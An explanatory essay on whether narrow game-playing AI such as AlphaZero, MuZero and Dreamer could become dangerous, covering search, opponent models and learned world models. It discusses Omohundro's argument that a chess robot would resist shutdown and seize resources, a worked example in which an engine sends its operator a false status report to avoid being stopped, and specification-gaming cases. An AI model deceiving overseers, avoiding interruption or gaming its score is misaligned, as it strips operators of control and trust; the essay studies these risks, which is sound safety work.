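# The safety of narrow game-playing AI, and how models of opponents, people and the world change it

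## What a game-playing program contains and what it leaves out

A game engine is a computer program that picks moves in a game such as chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go. The best engines have been stronger than any person for years. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Such an engine is a narrow system, meaning one built or trained for one kind of task, with no information about the world beyond it. Engines are an unusually clear example for people who study AI safety because they combine this lack of information with very great ability. Whether a narrow system can be dangerous, and what its makers would have to add before it could be, depends a good deal on what it contains.

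AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, is a good example because it has few parts and its design is still in use. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) starts from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the same family.

### The parts

Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play* that chess programs have had the same two main components since the 1950s. A search function looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores how good a position is. In older engines, strong human players helped write the evaluation function by hand. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced this handwritten function with a neural network in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

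The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move and a single number called the value. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves to search. They form a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each position, usually by giving probabilities to moves. The value estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

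For chess, AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 moves, which combine 64 starting squares with 73 ways of moving a piece. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. AlphaZero's action space, the full set of outputs it can produce, consists of those moves and resignation, which occurs when its estimated chance of winning falls below a fixed threshold.

AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of chess as code. Its search calls that code to find the position that follows a move, detect the end of a game and score the result. This code is AlphaZero's environment model, meaning whatever a system uses to predict the consequences of its actions. It is complete and exact from the start, whereas some later systems have to learn their models.

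### How it chooses a move

The network could simply play its most probable move. It does much better with tree search, which means looking ahead by trying out moves and replies inside a model of the game. AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go. The search builds a tree of positions, one simulated line of play at a time. For each move the tree stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far n, and the average value Q of the positions that the search has reached through that move. In every position the simulation follows the move with the largest Q + U, where Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, define U as

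U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q summarizes what the search has found so far about a move. U is a bonus for moves with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice comes to depend on Q in a long search.

Take a position with three legal moves, c set to 1, and 16 visits already made. (The numbers are invented.)

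| Move | P | n | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The square root of 16 is 4, so U for move B is 0.3 × 4 / 5, or 0.24. B has the largest sum of Q and U, so the simulation follows it. The search then applies the same rule to the other side's move, with values counted from that side's point of view. Suppose it reaches a reply that the tree does not yet contain. The search adds the new position, and the network evaluates it at −0.55 for the player choosing between A, B and C, which means the reply is strong. The search passes this value back up the path. B's four earlier visits averaged 0.20, for a total of 0.80. The fifth visit lowers the total to 0.25 and Q to 0.05. Move A now scores 0.31 against 0.26 for B, and the next simulation goes to A.

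During training, AlphaZero ran 800 such simulations for each move. It then chose a move based on how often the simulations had visited each one. If moves A, B and C had 620, 160 and 20 visits, it would always play A in a match. In training it would play A with a probability of 77.5%, its share of the visits, which kept the training games varied.

Real searches go much further. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trace one of AlphaZero's searches, from a match against Stockfish, then the computer champion, as it grows from a hundred simulations to a million. The search explored pushing one pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed another to d5. In that match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. It won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

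Silver and colleagues measured how much of this strength comes from looking ahead in Go. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

### Self-play

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to noise. It learns by self-play, training in which a program plays against copies of itself. The search picks every move for both sides, the rules give the result, and the training procedure then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

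(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the actual result and v is the value that the network predicted. In the second, which is summed over the moves, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move and p is the network's own probability for it. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The network therefore learns to predict both who will win and what the search would choose. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. In chess, this loop ran for 44 million games over about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

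A training signal is the score or feedback that shapes a system's behaviour. AlphaZero's signal combines the result of the game with the visit counts, which come from the network and the rules. It uses no human games. DeepMind (2018) described the algorithms as having no knowledge of a game beyond its basic rules, which matches the technical description. The method is general enough to learn three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one. The chess network cannot take a Go board as input or produce a Go move.

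### What reaches the program

Silver and colleagues list everything the chess network receives. It is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of the board:

- for each of the last eight positions, 12 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, and 2 that count repetitions (112 in all);
- 1 for the colour of the player to move;
- 1 for the number of moves played so far;
- 4 for the right to castle;
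- 1 for the number of moves without progress, because 50 of those make a draw.

The inputs in that list closest to a measure of time are two move counters. The operators set the search limit, such as 800 simulations or three hours for a whole game, and the network doesn't receive the number of seconds left. It also doesn't receive the opponent's name or rating, or any sign of whether the opponent is a person. None of the grids describes the computer that runs the program, the people who own it, or an off switch.

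The outputs have the same gap, since none of the 4,672 moves refers to any of these things. The training signal has it too. The network can learn from a game only once the game has a result. If someone shuts the program down halfway through a training game, that game has no z. It does not count as a loss, so nothing in the training pushes the network towards preventing the interruption. All three gaps are obstacles to a well-known argument about a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to unplug it.

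### The opponent inside the search

AlphaZero's search chooses the opponent's replies with the same network and the same Q + U rule that it uses for its own moves, so the opponent in its lookahead is a copy of AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues say that one may view the search itself as a self-play algorithm. Joshi says that in ordinary search of this kind, each side assumes the other will also search as well as possible.

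AlphaZero makes the same calculation against a nervous beginner as against a grandmaster, provided that the position and the moves leading to it are the same. Suppose a move sets a trap that would catch nine people in ten but loses a pawn to the correct reply. As the search finds that reply, it explores the line more and more often, and the trap ends up with roughly the value of a lost pawn, even though most people would fall into it.

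The eight-position history could reveal something about the opponent, because it contains their latest moves, and a blunder among them is a clue to who made it. But in training the opponent was always the current version of the same program, so the network never had different kinds of player to tell apart.

An opponent model is a prediction of how a particular opponent, or type of opponent, will act. AlphaZero has only itself as a stand-in, and it is a poor likeness of a person. Silver and colleagues tested something close to this in Go, by training a second network of the same design to predict human moves. On professional games that network picked the human's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network. The self-play program was nevertheless the far better player, and was beating its human-trained rival within a day of starting to learn. Predicting people and beating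 them turned out to be different skills. (Programmers can also change the search so that it assumes a weaker opponent, as Joshi does.)

### Safe play and profitable play

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the minimax theorem as the central result for two-player games of this kind. According to the theorem, the most a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, equals the least the opponent can hold that player to. This amount is the value of the game. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent.

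A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. Exploitability measures how much an opponent playing a best response can gain against a strategy. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the standard two-player definition as the value of the game minus the strategy's expected result against a best response. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

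Rock, paper, scissors illustrates these ideas. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the game's value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to play paper every round. This wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25, which is that opponent's exploitability. Equilibrium play averages 0 against the same opponent. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because anyone who notices can play scissors every round. A program that acts on a model of its opponent can likewise gain more against that opponent while becoming more exploitable itself.

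Silver and colleagues note the common belief that chess is a draw with best play. If the belief is right, an equilibrium player never loses, so AlphaZero's six losses to Stockfish show that it was not one. Its 155 wins do not measure its exploitability, because nobody had designed Stockfish to beat AlphaZero in particular. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which exploit one opponent's quirks but remain vulnerable to attack themselves. That paper computes exact best responses instead. This is infeasible for full-size chess or Go, so a tester has to look for a good attacker and treat its winnings as a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

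### Three questions and three kinds of harm

AlphaZero's model represents chess positions and their likely results, its outputs determine which move it plays, and its training signal rewards winning or, failing that, drawing. When a programmer adds something to the system, it helps to ask which of these have changed and how.

A game-playing program's model, outputs and reward can each change separately. Attaching a robot arm lets the program move real objects, though its model still covers only the board. Giving it a file of the opponent's past games expands its model, but its outputs are still moves. A company could also leave both unchanged and reward the program for how long customers keep playing, and it might then learn to keep games close instead of winning them.

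"Dangerous" also covers at least three things. A program can fail at its own task, for instance by misjudging a rare position and losing a won game. It can harm the people who encounter it even without malfunctioning, as when a tournament player cheats an opponent by consulting an engine. Its operators may also be unable to stop it, because it keeps acting or works against correction after they try to shut it down or change it.

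A program can fail at its task, resist its operators or help someone misuse it, and evidence of one of these problems is often weak evidence of the others, or none. High exploitability suggests that a program may fail, but doesn't show whether it would ever resist its operators. An engine that stops at the first request can still help someone cheat. AlphaZero's six losses to Stockfish were failures of the program, but they injured nobody and had no bearing on whether DeepMind could switch the machine off.

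## Can a program that knows only its game be dangerous?

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), opens with a question: "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" He answered that, without special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Chess engines do none of these things. Omohundro's reasoning is mostly sound, but it assumes a robot that differs from a chess engine in several ways.

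### The argument about the chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so if it always takes the action with the most expected wins, it will act to stay plugged in. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will look for a way to stop the roboticist permanently, because its score doesn't penalize murder.

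The other behaviours follow in the same way. The robot breaks into computers because more computing power would improve its chess. It robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It copies itself so that the copies can keep playing if someone destroys the original. If a programmer tries to make it play checkers as well, it resists, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. Nobody has to program them in, and the robot follows them unless something in its design counteracts them.

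Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces each drive to an if-then sentence. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while switched off, you should try to stay on. The "if" in such a sentence hides several premises. The argument about the off switch needs at least five:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the current game, so that playing or winning more games is better.
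2. It chooses actions by predicting how they will affect that goal.
3. Its predictions include the switch, the people who might use it, and the games it would miss.
4. Some action available to it affects the switch or those people.
5. Nothing in the goal outweighs the benefit of staying on.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) includes some of these premises in his definition of an intelligent system. Such a system pursues a goal by taking actions in the world, and for his argument he also assumes it has some ability to model their future effects. He adds that systems face the same pressures whatever their design, whether they are neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. That holds for systems that fit the definition, but a chess engine fits only part of it.

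### What an actual engine lacks

Two of the five premises hold for AlphaZero, and the other three fail. AlphaZero uses search to choose moves by predicting their effects, and it has no competing goal that would make it accept shutdown.

AlphaZero's goal ends with the game, because its network predicts only that game's result and nothing adds up results across games. By this measure, an engine that wins its only game has done as well as one that wins a thousand. AlphaZero therefore loses nothing by missing tomorrow's games, unlike Omohundro's robot.

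A program that models only its game can predict only what happens on the board. No position in its environment model represents a machine that someone has switched off, so its search cannot predict that a strange move might lead someone to switch the machine off.

The argument about resources also fails. Computing power clearly helps, since search made AlphaGo Zero far stronger, but none of the program's outputs can obtain another processor. AlphaZero also could not resist changes to its goal. The training procedure kept altering its weights, and the network did not predict those changes and had no move that could prevent them.

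Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics, which makes its dependence on available actions easier to see. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent picks an action in each region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can pick. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

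U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why the agent often has a reason to interfere with such a region anyway. Extra resources never reduce what the agent can do, so if it gets back at least as many as it uses to collect them, it loses nothing and may gain elsewhere. Suppose region 1 is a chessboard and region 2 is a stranger's data centre. The agent places no value on the data centre, but if processors from it would allow a deeper search and a better result on the board, the best plan includes taking them.

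The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model chooses among all feasible plans in every region. If AlphaZero can act only in the chess region, none of its feasible plans affects the data centre, and it has nothing to seize. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it."

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, raises a different objection, that the argument assumes one design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores explicit statements about the world, calculates a utility for each outcome, and treats its own conclusions as certain. He thinks a mind built from many weak constraints, as he believes the human mind is, would take far more account of context. That may matter for general AI, but it does not explain why chess engines are harmless. AlphaZero is about as single-minded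 as Loosemore's worst case. It maximises an explicit number without checking whether its conclusions are sensible, but that number concerns a board game.

### The search space objection

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) research project, gets closer to the reason. The designers of a chess program define both its algorithm and the space of possibilities it searches, which is the game of chess. People can speak loosely of the program's goal, but according to the post, that goal has meaning only within the game. On this view, a chess program could not, by definition, leave the game in order to win at chess, and more computing power would not change that.

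One objection is that the designers could make the space larger. The post replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because the larger space already contains the dangerous tactics. If someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it would not be surprising if the drone killed its chess opponent.

The objection refutes the claim that chess engines are dangerous as they stand. But the drone example weakens it considerably, because developers who connect a program to new tools or data enlarge the space it searches, and whether the result is safe depends on what that space now contains. The objection also depends on designers knowing where the space ends, and sometimes they don't.

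The term "search space" is also ambiguous. It can mean the outputs that a program can produce or the consequences that its model predicts for them. The distinction hardly matters for an ordinary chess engine, where both cover only the game, but it matters a great deal for a puzzle about Go.

### Death threats on a Go board

AlphaGo could, in principle, win by spelling out a death threat in stones and frightening its opponent into resigning. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, exactly enough for a five-letter word if each letter is three points wide with an empty line between letters. AlphaGo could write the word using only legal moves, if the opponent did not get in the way. People who discuss AI safety have asked why it never does this.

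The 2025 forum exchange *Chess bots do not have goals* offers two explanations for the safety of game engines, and the Go threat is a useful test of both. The first, from the opening post, is that a trained chess program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't look for more games or set traps for weak players. Its legal moves look like attempts to win, but many different goals would produce the same moves, and training doesn't favour the few that would also produce behaviour that looks like trying to win in the wider world.

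An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about the cause, arguing that chess systems are safe because their action space is very small, "not because they aren't pursuing goals." With so few outputs, a tester could list them all in advance and check each one. The first writer concluded that safety depends on the narrowness of the training environment, not the number of outputs. Both agreed that actual chess engines are safe, and the MIRI employee had never heard a colleague claim that enough optimisation would make one dangerous.

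A Go program has only 362 outputs, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. No single stone is a threat, but spelling a five-letter word takes about fifty stones, and nobody could list every sequence of fifty moves. A small action space therefore doesn't rule out a threat, but it does limit the damage, since a Go board gives a program very few ways to hurt anyone. This explanation is enough for the MIRI employee's concern, which was outputs that could kill everyone, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo never tries to frighten people.

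Narrow training better explains why AlphaGo doesn't use its stones to write threats. It learned from the games of strong human players, who don't write threats on the board, and from playing against copies of itself, which can't read them. Placing fifty stones badly to spell out a threat would lose the game, so training pushes the program away from those moves. Training it for longer, or on a larger board, would not teach it to make threats.

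If the training opponents were instead accurate simulations of people, some of whom resign when they read a threat, the program would still have the same 362 outputs. But the threat would win some games, so a program that stumbled on it could learn to use it.

A program that searches can find moves it never made in training, so what its search model contains matters separately from what training rewarded. Suppose a programmer left AlphaGo's network alone but changed the opponent in its search to a person who resigns on reading a threat. A long enough search could find the threat without any training on threats. In practice the program would probably miss a threat that took fifty stones to spell out, because that is a long way to look ahead.

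### An off switch inside the model

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the model alone can change. An engine has to choose between two moves. If the game runs to its end, move A wins 60% of the time and move B wins 55%. But A looks so odd that the operator stops the machine 30% of the time, and a stopped game does not count as a win. The operator never stops the machine after B.

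An engine that models only the board gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B 55%, so it plays A. If its model also includes the operator, the engine multiplies A's 60% by the 70% chance that the operator lets the game continue. That gives 42%, so it plays B. Its goal, chess skill and available moves are unchanged. With these winning chances, the engine switches to B once the operator stops more than one in twelve games after A.

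Playing B harms nobody, and the operator may prefer it. But the same calculation favours anything that makes a stop less likely. Suppose the machine has a third option, which is to play A and also send the operator a false report that all its parts are working normally, and that this report reduces the chance of a stop from 30% to 2%.

| Option | Score with a model of the board alone | Score with a model that includes the operator |
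|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| A and a false report | 60% | 58.8% |

The engine with the larger model now deceives its operator, because 58.8% is the highest score in its column. The engine that models only the board gives the false report and plain A the same score, so it might send the report by chance to break the tie, but not because of the report's effect on the operator. Planned deception in this example requires both a way to send the report and a model of its effect, and AlphaZero has neither.

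### Incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for finding such cases. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which one node stands for the decision, one or more for utility, and the rest for other variables. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the example, the move affects whether the machine wins both directly, through the play on the board, and indirectly, through whether the operator stops the machine.

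An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of getting utility. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) informally describes this as a question of what the agent is both interested in and able to control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the idea exact with a counterfactual, written U with the subscript X_d. This is the utility the agent would get if the variable X behaved as it would under decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. If it differs from the ordinary utility U for some d, then, to a first approximation, the agent can gain utility by controlling X or lose utility if it loses that control.

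In the choice between A and B, the best decision is B, with a score of 55%. If the machine plays B but the operator responds as if it had played A, the operator stops 30% of the games and the score falls to 0.70 × 55%, or 38.5%. The position on the board is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the stop. The machine therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the stop.

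Everitt and colleagues showed that, for a single decision, we can often rule out such an incentive without any numbers. A diagram allows the incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable and on to utility. Without such a chain, no probabilities can create the incentive. If there is a chain, some probabilities would create it, but the actual ones may not.

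This suggests two ways to remove the incentive in the chess example. The operator could stop games at times fixed in advance, which cuts the arrow from the move to the stop. Or the scorer could give a stopped game the result it would have reached, which cuts the arrow from the stop to winning. The second is harder, because somebody has to estimate that result fairly.

The method also separates an incentive from a mere benefit. Decision theorists have long used the value of control, which *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains with a hypothetical wizard. It is the most a decision maker should pay the wizard to set an uncertain variable in the best way. A wizard who sped up AlphaZero's computer would be worth a lot by this measure. But an incentive that predicts behaviour should apply only to variables the agent can influence within the model. No chess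 move speeds up the computer, so AlphaZero has no such incentive to speed it up within the model.

A planning program's incentives depend on the diagram its own model contains. AlphaZero's model contains no operator, so its planner has no incentive to influence one. For a program that learns by trial and error, the diagram has to show the actual training setup, with every route from the program's outputs to its score, including any that neither the program nor its makers have represented.

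### Trial and error without a model

A learning process can favour an action because of an effect outside the game, even if nothing in the program represents that effect. The action only has to occur during training, produce the effect, and score well often enough. This is the best objection to the view that a program with no model of the world is safe.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs. One is about a tournament for students at the University of Texas, who wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe that required five in a row on a board with no edges. One entry was a neural network that took in the board and output the coordinates of its next move. Its designers had evolved it, which means that a computer tried many networks, kept the ones that won most, and varied those to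 produce new ones. The network could output coordinates extremely far from the rest of the game.

The networks that evolved played such a distant move almost immediately. The move was useless on the board, but many opposing programs stored the board in memory as a grid and enlarged it to include each new move. A square grid a million cells wide has a trillion cells, which take up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per cell. These opponents ran out of memory and crashed, so the evolved player won by forfeit.

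The winning network contained nothing about memory or crashes. It needed only to produce large coordinates, because the tournament's scoring counted the resulting crashes as wins. The episode also shows that a search space defined by people can include more than they intended. The students meant to build a space of tic-tac-toe moves, but it included moves that crashed other people's software. A program that knew only its game therefore did cause harm, though the harm was very minor.

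The MIRI employee's explanation works better here than it did for the Go threat, because a small action space would have prevented this. AlphaZero can't choose a square a million places away, since its fixed list of moves covers only the board.

But a small action space is no protection when legal actions can trigger a bug in the game. *Back to Basics* (2018), by Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues, describes an example in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour. They trained networks with an evolution strategy, which adds random changes to a network's weights, scores each variant by playing the game, and combines the best ones. After finishing the first level, one network hopped between the cubes in a seemingly random pattern. Instead of the game moving on to the next level, the cubes began to blink and the score rose towards a million.

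The network had found a bug that the researchers did not know about, using only the ordinary controls. It could not trigger the bug reliably, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games with different starting conditions. It averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Two other networks trained with the same method for the same five hours averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

Both cases are specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Evolved robots have similarly exploited errors in simulated physics. Both cases are also selected examples. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so they show that specification gaming happens but not how often.

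Trial and error is seriously limited because a learner can benefit from an unintended effect only if the scoring rewards it. If a far-off move had crashed the opponent but no result had been recorded, evolution would have had nothing to select. Trial and error is also very unlikely to find a plan of twenty precise steps that is rewarded only at the end. A planner can find such a plan if its model covers the steps, while a learner without a model usually needs some reward along the way.

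### Learners that people sometimes stop

An off switch can give a learner this kind of feedback. If its operators stop it repeatedly during training and the stops lower its score, it may learn to avoid whatever came before them, even if it has no concept of a switch. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override, in which the operator chooses the machine's actions in place of its own policy. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't change what it learns to do when it acts for itself. It should come to act as well as it would without interruptions, and should not learn to avoid or seek them.

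Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value Q of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move their estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation
- Sarsa: r + γ × the Q of the action that the machine actually takes next

Here r is the immediate reward and γ sets how much later rewards count. In the example of moves A and B, γ is 1 and there is no reward before the end of the game. If the operator stops the machine by making it resign, the result is worth 0. Playing on after A is worth 0.60. Sarsa averages over what happens, including the forced resignations, so its value for A settles at 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42, and it learns to play B. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is to play on, whether or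 not the operator allows it. Its value for A therefore stays at 0.60, and it continues to play A.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, as long as interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change, which is to compute its update target from the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed. They also showed how to make idealised learners with unlimited computing power safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

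The proof depends on how the machine's training records an interruption. If the operator cuts the power and the game server records only a loss, the learner can't set it aside as a forced resignation and treats it as an ordinary result of playing A. Q-learning then also arrives at 42% and switches to B.

AlphaZero's training gives an unfinished game no result, which avoids that problem but can create the opposite one. Suppose operators stop only games that the machine is about to lose. Of every 100 games after move A, the machine wins 60, the operators stop 30, and 10 are played to a loss. The record then shows 60 wins in 70 games, or 86%. A learner trained on that record would favour moves that get its losing games stopped.

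The proof also assumes that the override works. It covers what a machine learns from interruptions, and doesn't ensure that the operator can still reach the switch. An ordinary planner whose programmers have written the operator's 30% into its model doesn't need to learn from interruptions, and plays B before anyone has touched the switch.

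## Adding a model of the environment

A programmer who writes an operator into an engine's model knows that the operator is there. Programmers have a harder time knowing what a model contains when the program learns it from experience, because the contents then depend on the data and the training signal. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its model this way and plays chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games without any rules written into its search.

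Planning by search had relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, which are often missing in practical settings such as robotics and industrial control, as Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. A program for such a setting has to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions. Researchers often call the result a world model, although, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, it needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

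### How MuZero replaces the rules

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function encodes recent observations as a set of numbers called the hidden state. In chess it takes in the last 100 board positions, and in Atari games the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
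- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero encodes the current position once and then applies the dynamics function three times, without producing the boards in between. The search otherwise works much like AlphaZero's.

While AlphaZero's search uses the rules at every step, MuZero excludes illegal moves only in the current position, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the search tree, it can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very little probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

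The program therefore looks ahead without using the rules, but ordinary code still uses them to run each real game, supply the legal moves and report the winner.

MuZero learns from stretches of its own recorded games. The training procedure encodes a position, applies the dynamics function to the next five actions in the record, and adjusts all three networks together to reduce this quantity:

Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

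Each ℓ measures the error in one prediction, and the sum runs over the steps. The first term, which is new, compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u. The other terms have the same purpose as in AlphaZero's training, although in Atari games z is an estimate of later rewards instead of a final result. No term compares the hidden state with the real position.

With its learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the strongest earlier program, in 42 of the 57 games. MuZero trained at Go with about a tenth of a second of search per move, but even with up to ten seconds per move, it played as well using its learned model as AlphaZero did using the exact rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model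 was less accurate on Atari games.

### What the model can leave out

Since only rewards, values and policies count in training, MuZero is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning", as Schrittwieser and colleagues put it. The formal idea behind this is value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy π and value function V in that set, and from every state, both give the same answer for

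expected value of r + γV(s′)

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the crowd in a tennis video game cheers half the time after a certain shot, and the player's position is worth 0.4 either way. A model that always predicts cheering gets half the screens wrong but every value right, so training on values won't correct it. Now suppose the cheering distracts the opponent, so the position is worth 0.6 with cheering and 0.4 without. The correct average is then 0.5, but the model predicts 0.6. Training would now reduce this error, but it could do so by making the model predict a single state worth 0.5 that never appears in the game.

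The survey concludes that such a model can be sufficient for a limited set of policies but inadequate for generating realistic observations. A model that describes a game poorly can therefore still be very useful for winning it.

A learned model need not contain anything outside the game. Records of chess positions don't include the operator. If the game results don't depend on the operator either, modeling the operator would not reduce any term in MuZero's training loss. The network might still keep useless information by accident, but it can't learn about an off switch from board positions.

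A camera above the board can show MuZero the operator's hand moving towards the switch. Whether training leads MuZero to represent the hand depends on how interrupted games are scored. If the record leaves them out, the hand may predict nothing. If they count as losses, a hand near the switch predicts a loss, and training favours a hidden state that represents the hand.

### Dreamer and the rest of the picture

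Dreamer, a family of programs from DeepMind and collaborators, is trained to capture more of what it observes than MuZero is. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Like MuZero, it encodes what it observes and predicts the next hidden state and reward. It also has a decoder that tries to reconstruct the original image from the hidden state, and training penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original.

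The crowd in the tennis game now matters even if it never affects a point, because a model that leaves it out reconstructs the screen badly. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, says that Dreamer's decoder forces all the information in the observation through the hidden state. In practice the decoder only encourages this, because losing a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error.

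The two programs also use their models differently. MuZero uses its model to search before every move. Dreamer trains a policy network, called the actor, on 16-step sequences predicted by its model, while a second network estimates the rewards after those steps. When Dreamer plays, the actor chooses each action without searching.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | Computed from rules in code | Learned | Learned |
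| What shapes the learned state | No learned environment model | Rewards, values and policies | Images, rewards, endings and predictability |
| Choice of action | Tree search | Tree search | Policy trained on imagined play |

Hafner and colleagues tested how much reconstruction matters on 14 tasks. In one version they prevented the reconstruction error from shaping the hidden state, and in another they did the same with the errors in rewards and values. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Developers therefore have an engineering reason to build models that keep information with no obvious connection to the score. MuZero's results in board games show that a program can do without reconstruction, at least where the observations are simple.

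DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same training settings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a randomly generated world, every DreamerV3 agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human examples.

At every step, Dreamer's model predicts whether the episode will continue, which matters for the off switch. The formula for the imagined return multiplies future rewards by this prediction, so they disappear once the model predicts an ending. If the training record marks an operator's stop as an ordinary ending, Dreamer can learn which situations come before a stop, and its actor can learn to avoid them if there are still rewards to collect. The observations must contain a warning sign, but no programmer has to write the operator into the model. Hafner and colleagues did not test this, but it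 follows from how the formula treats endings.

### Where learned models fail

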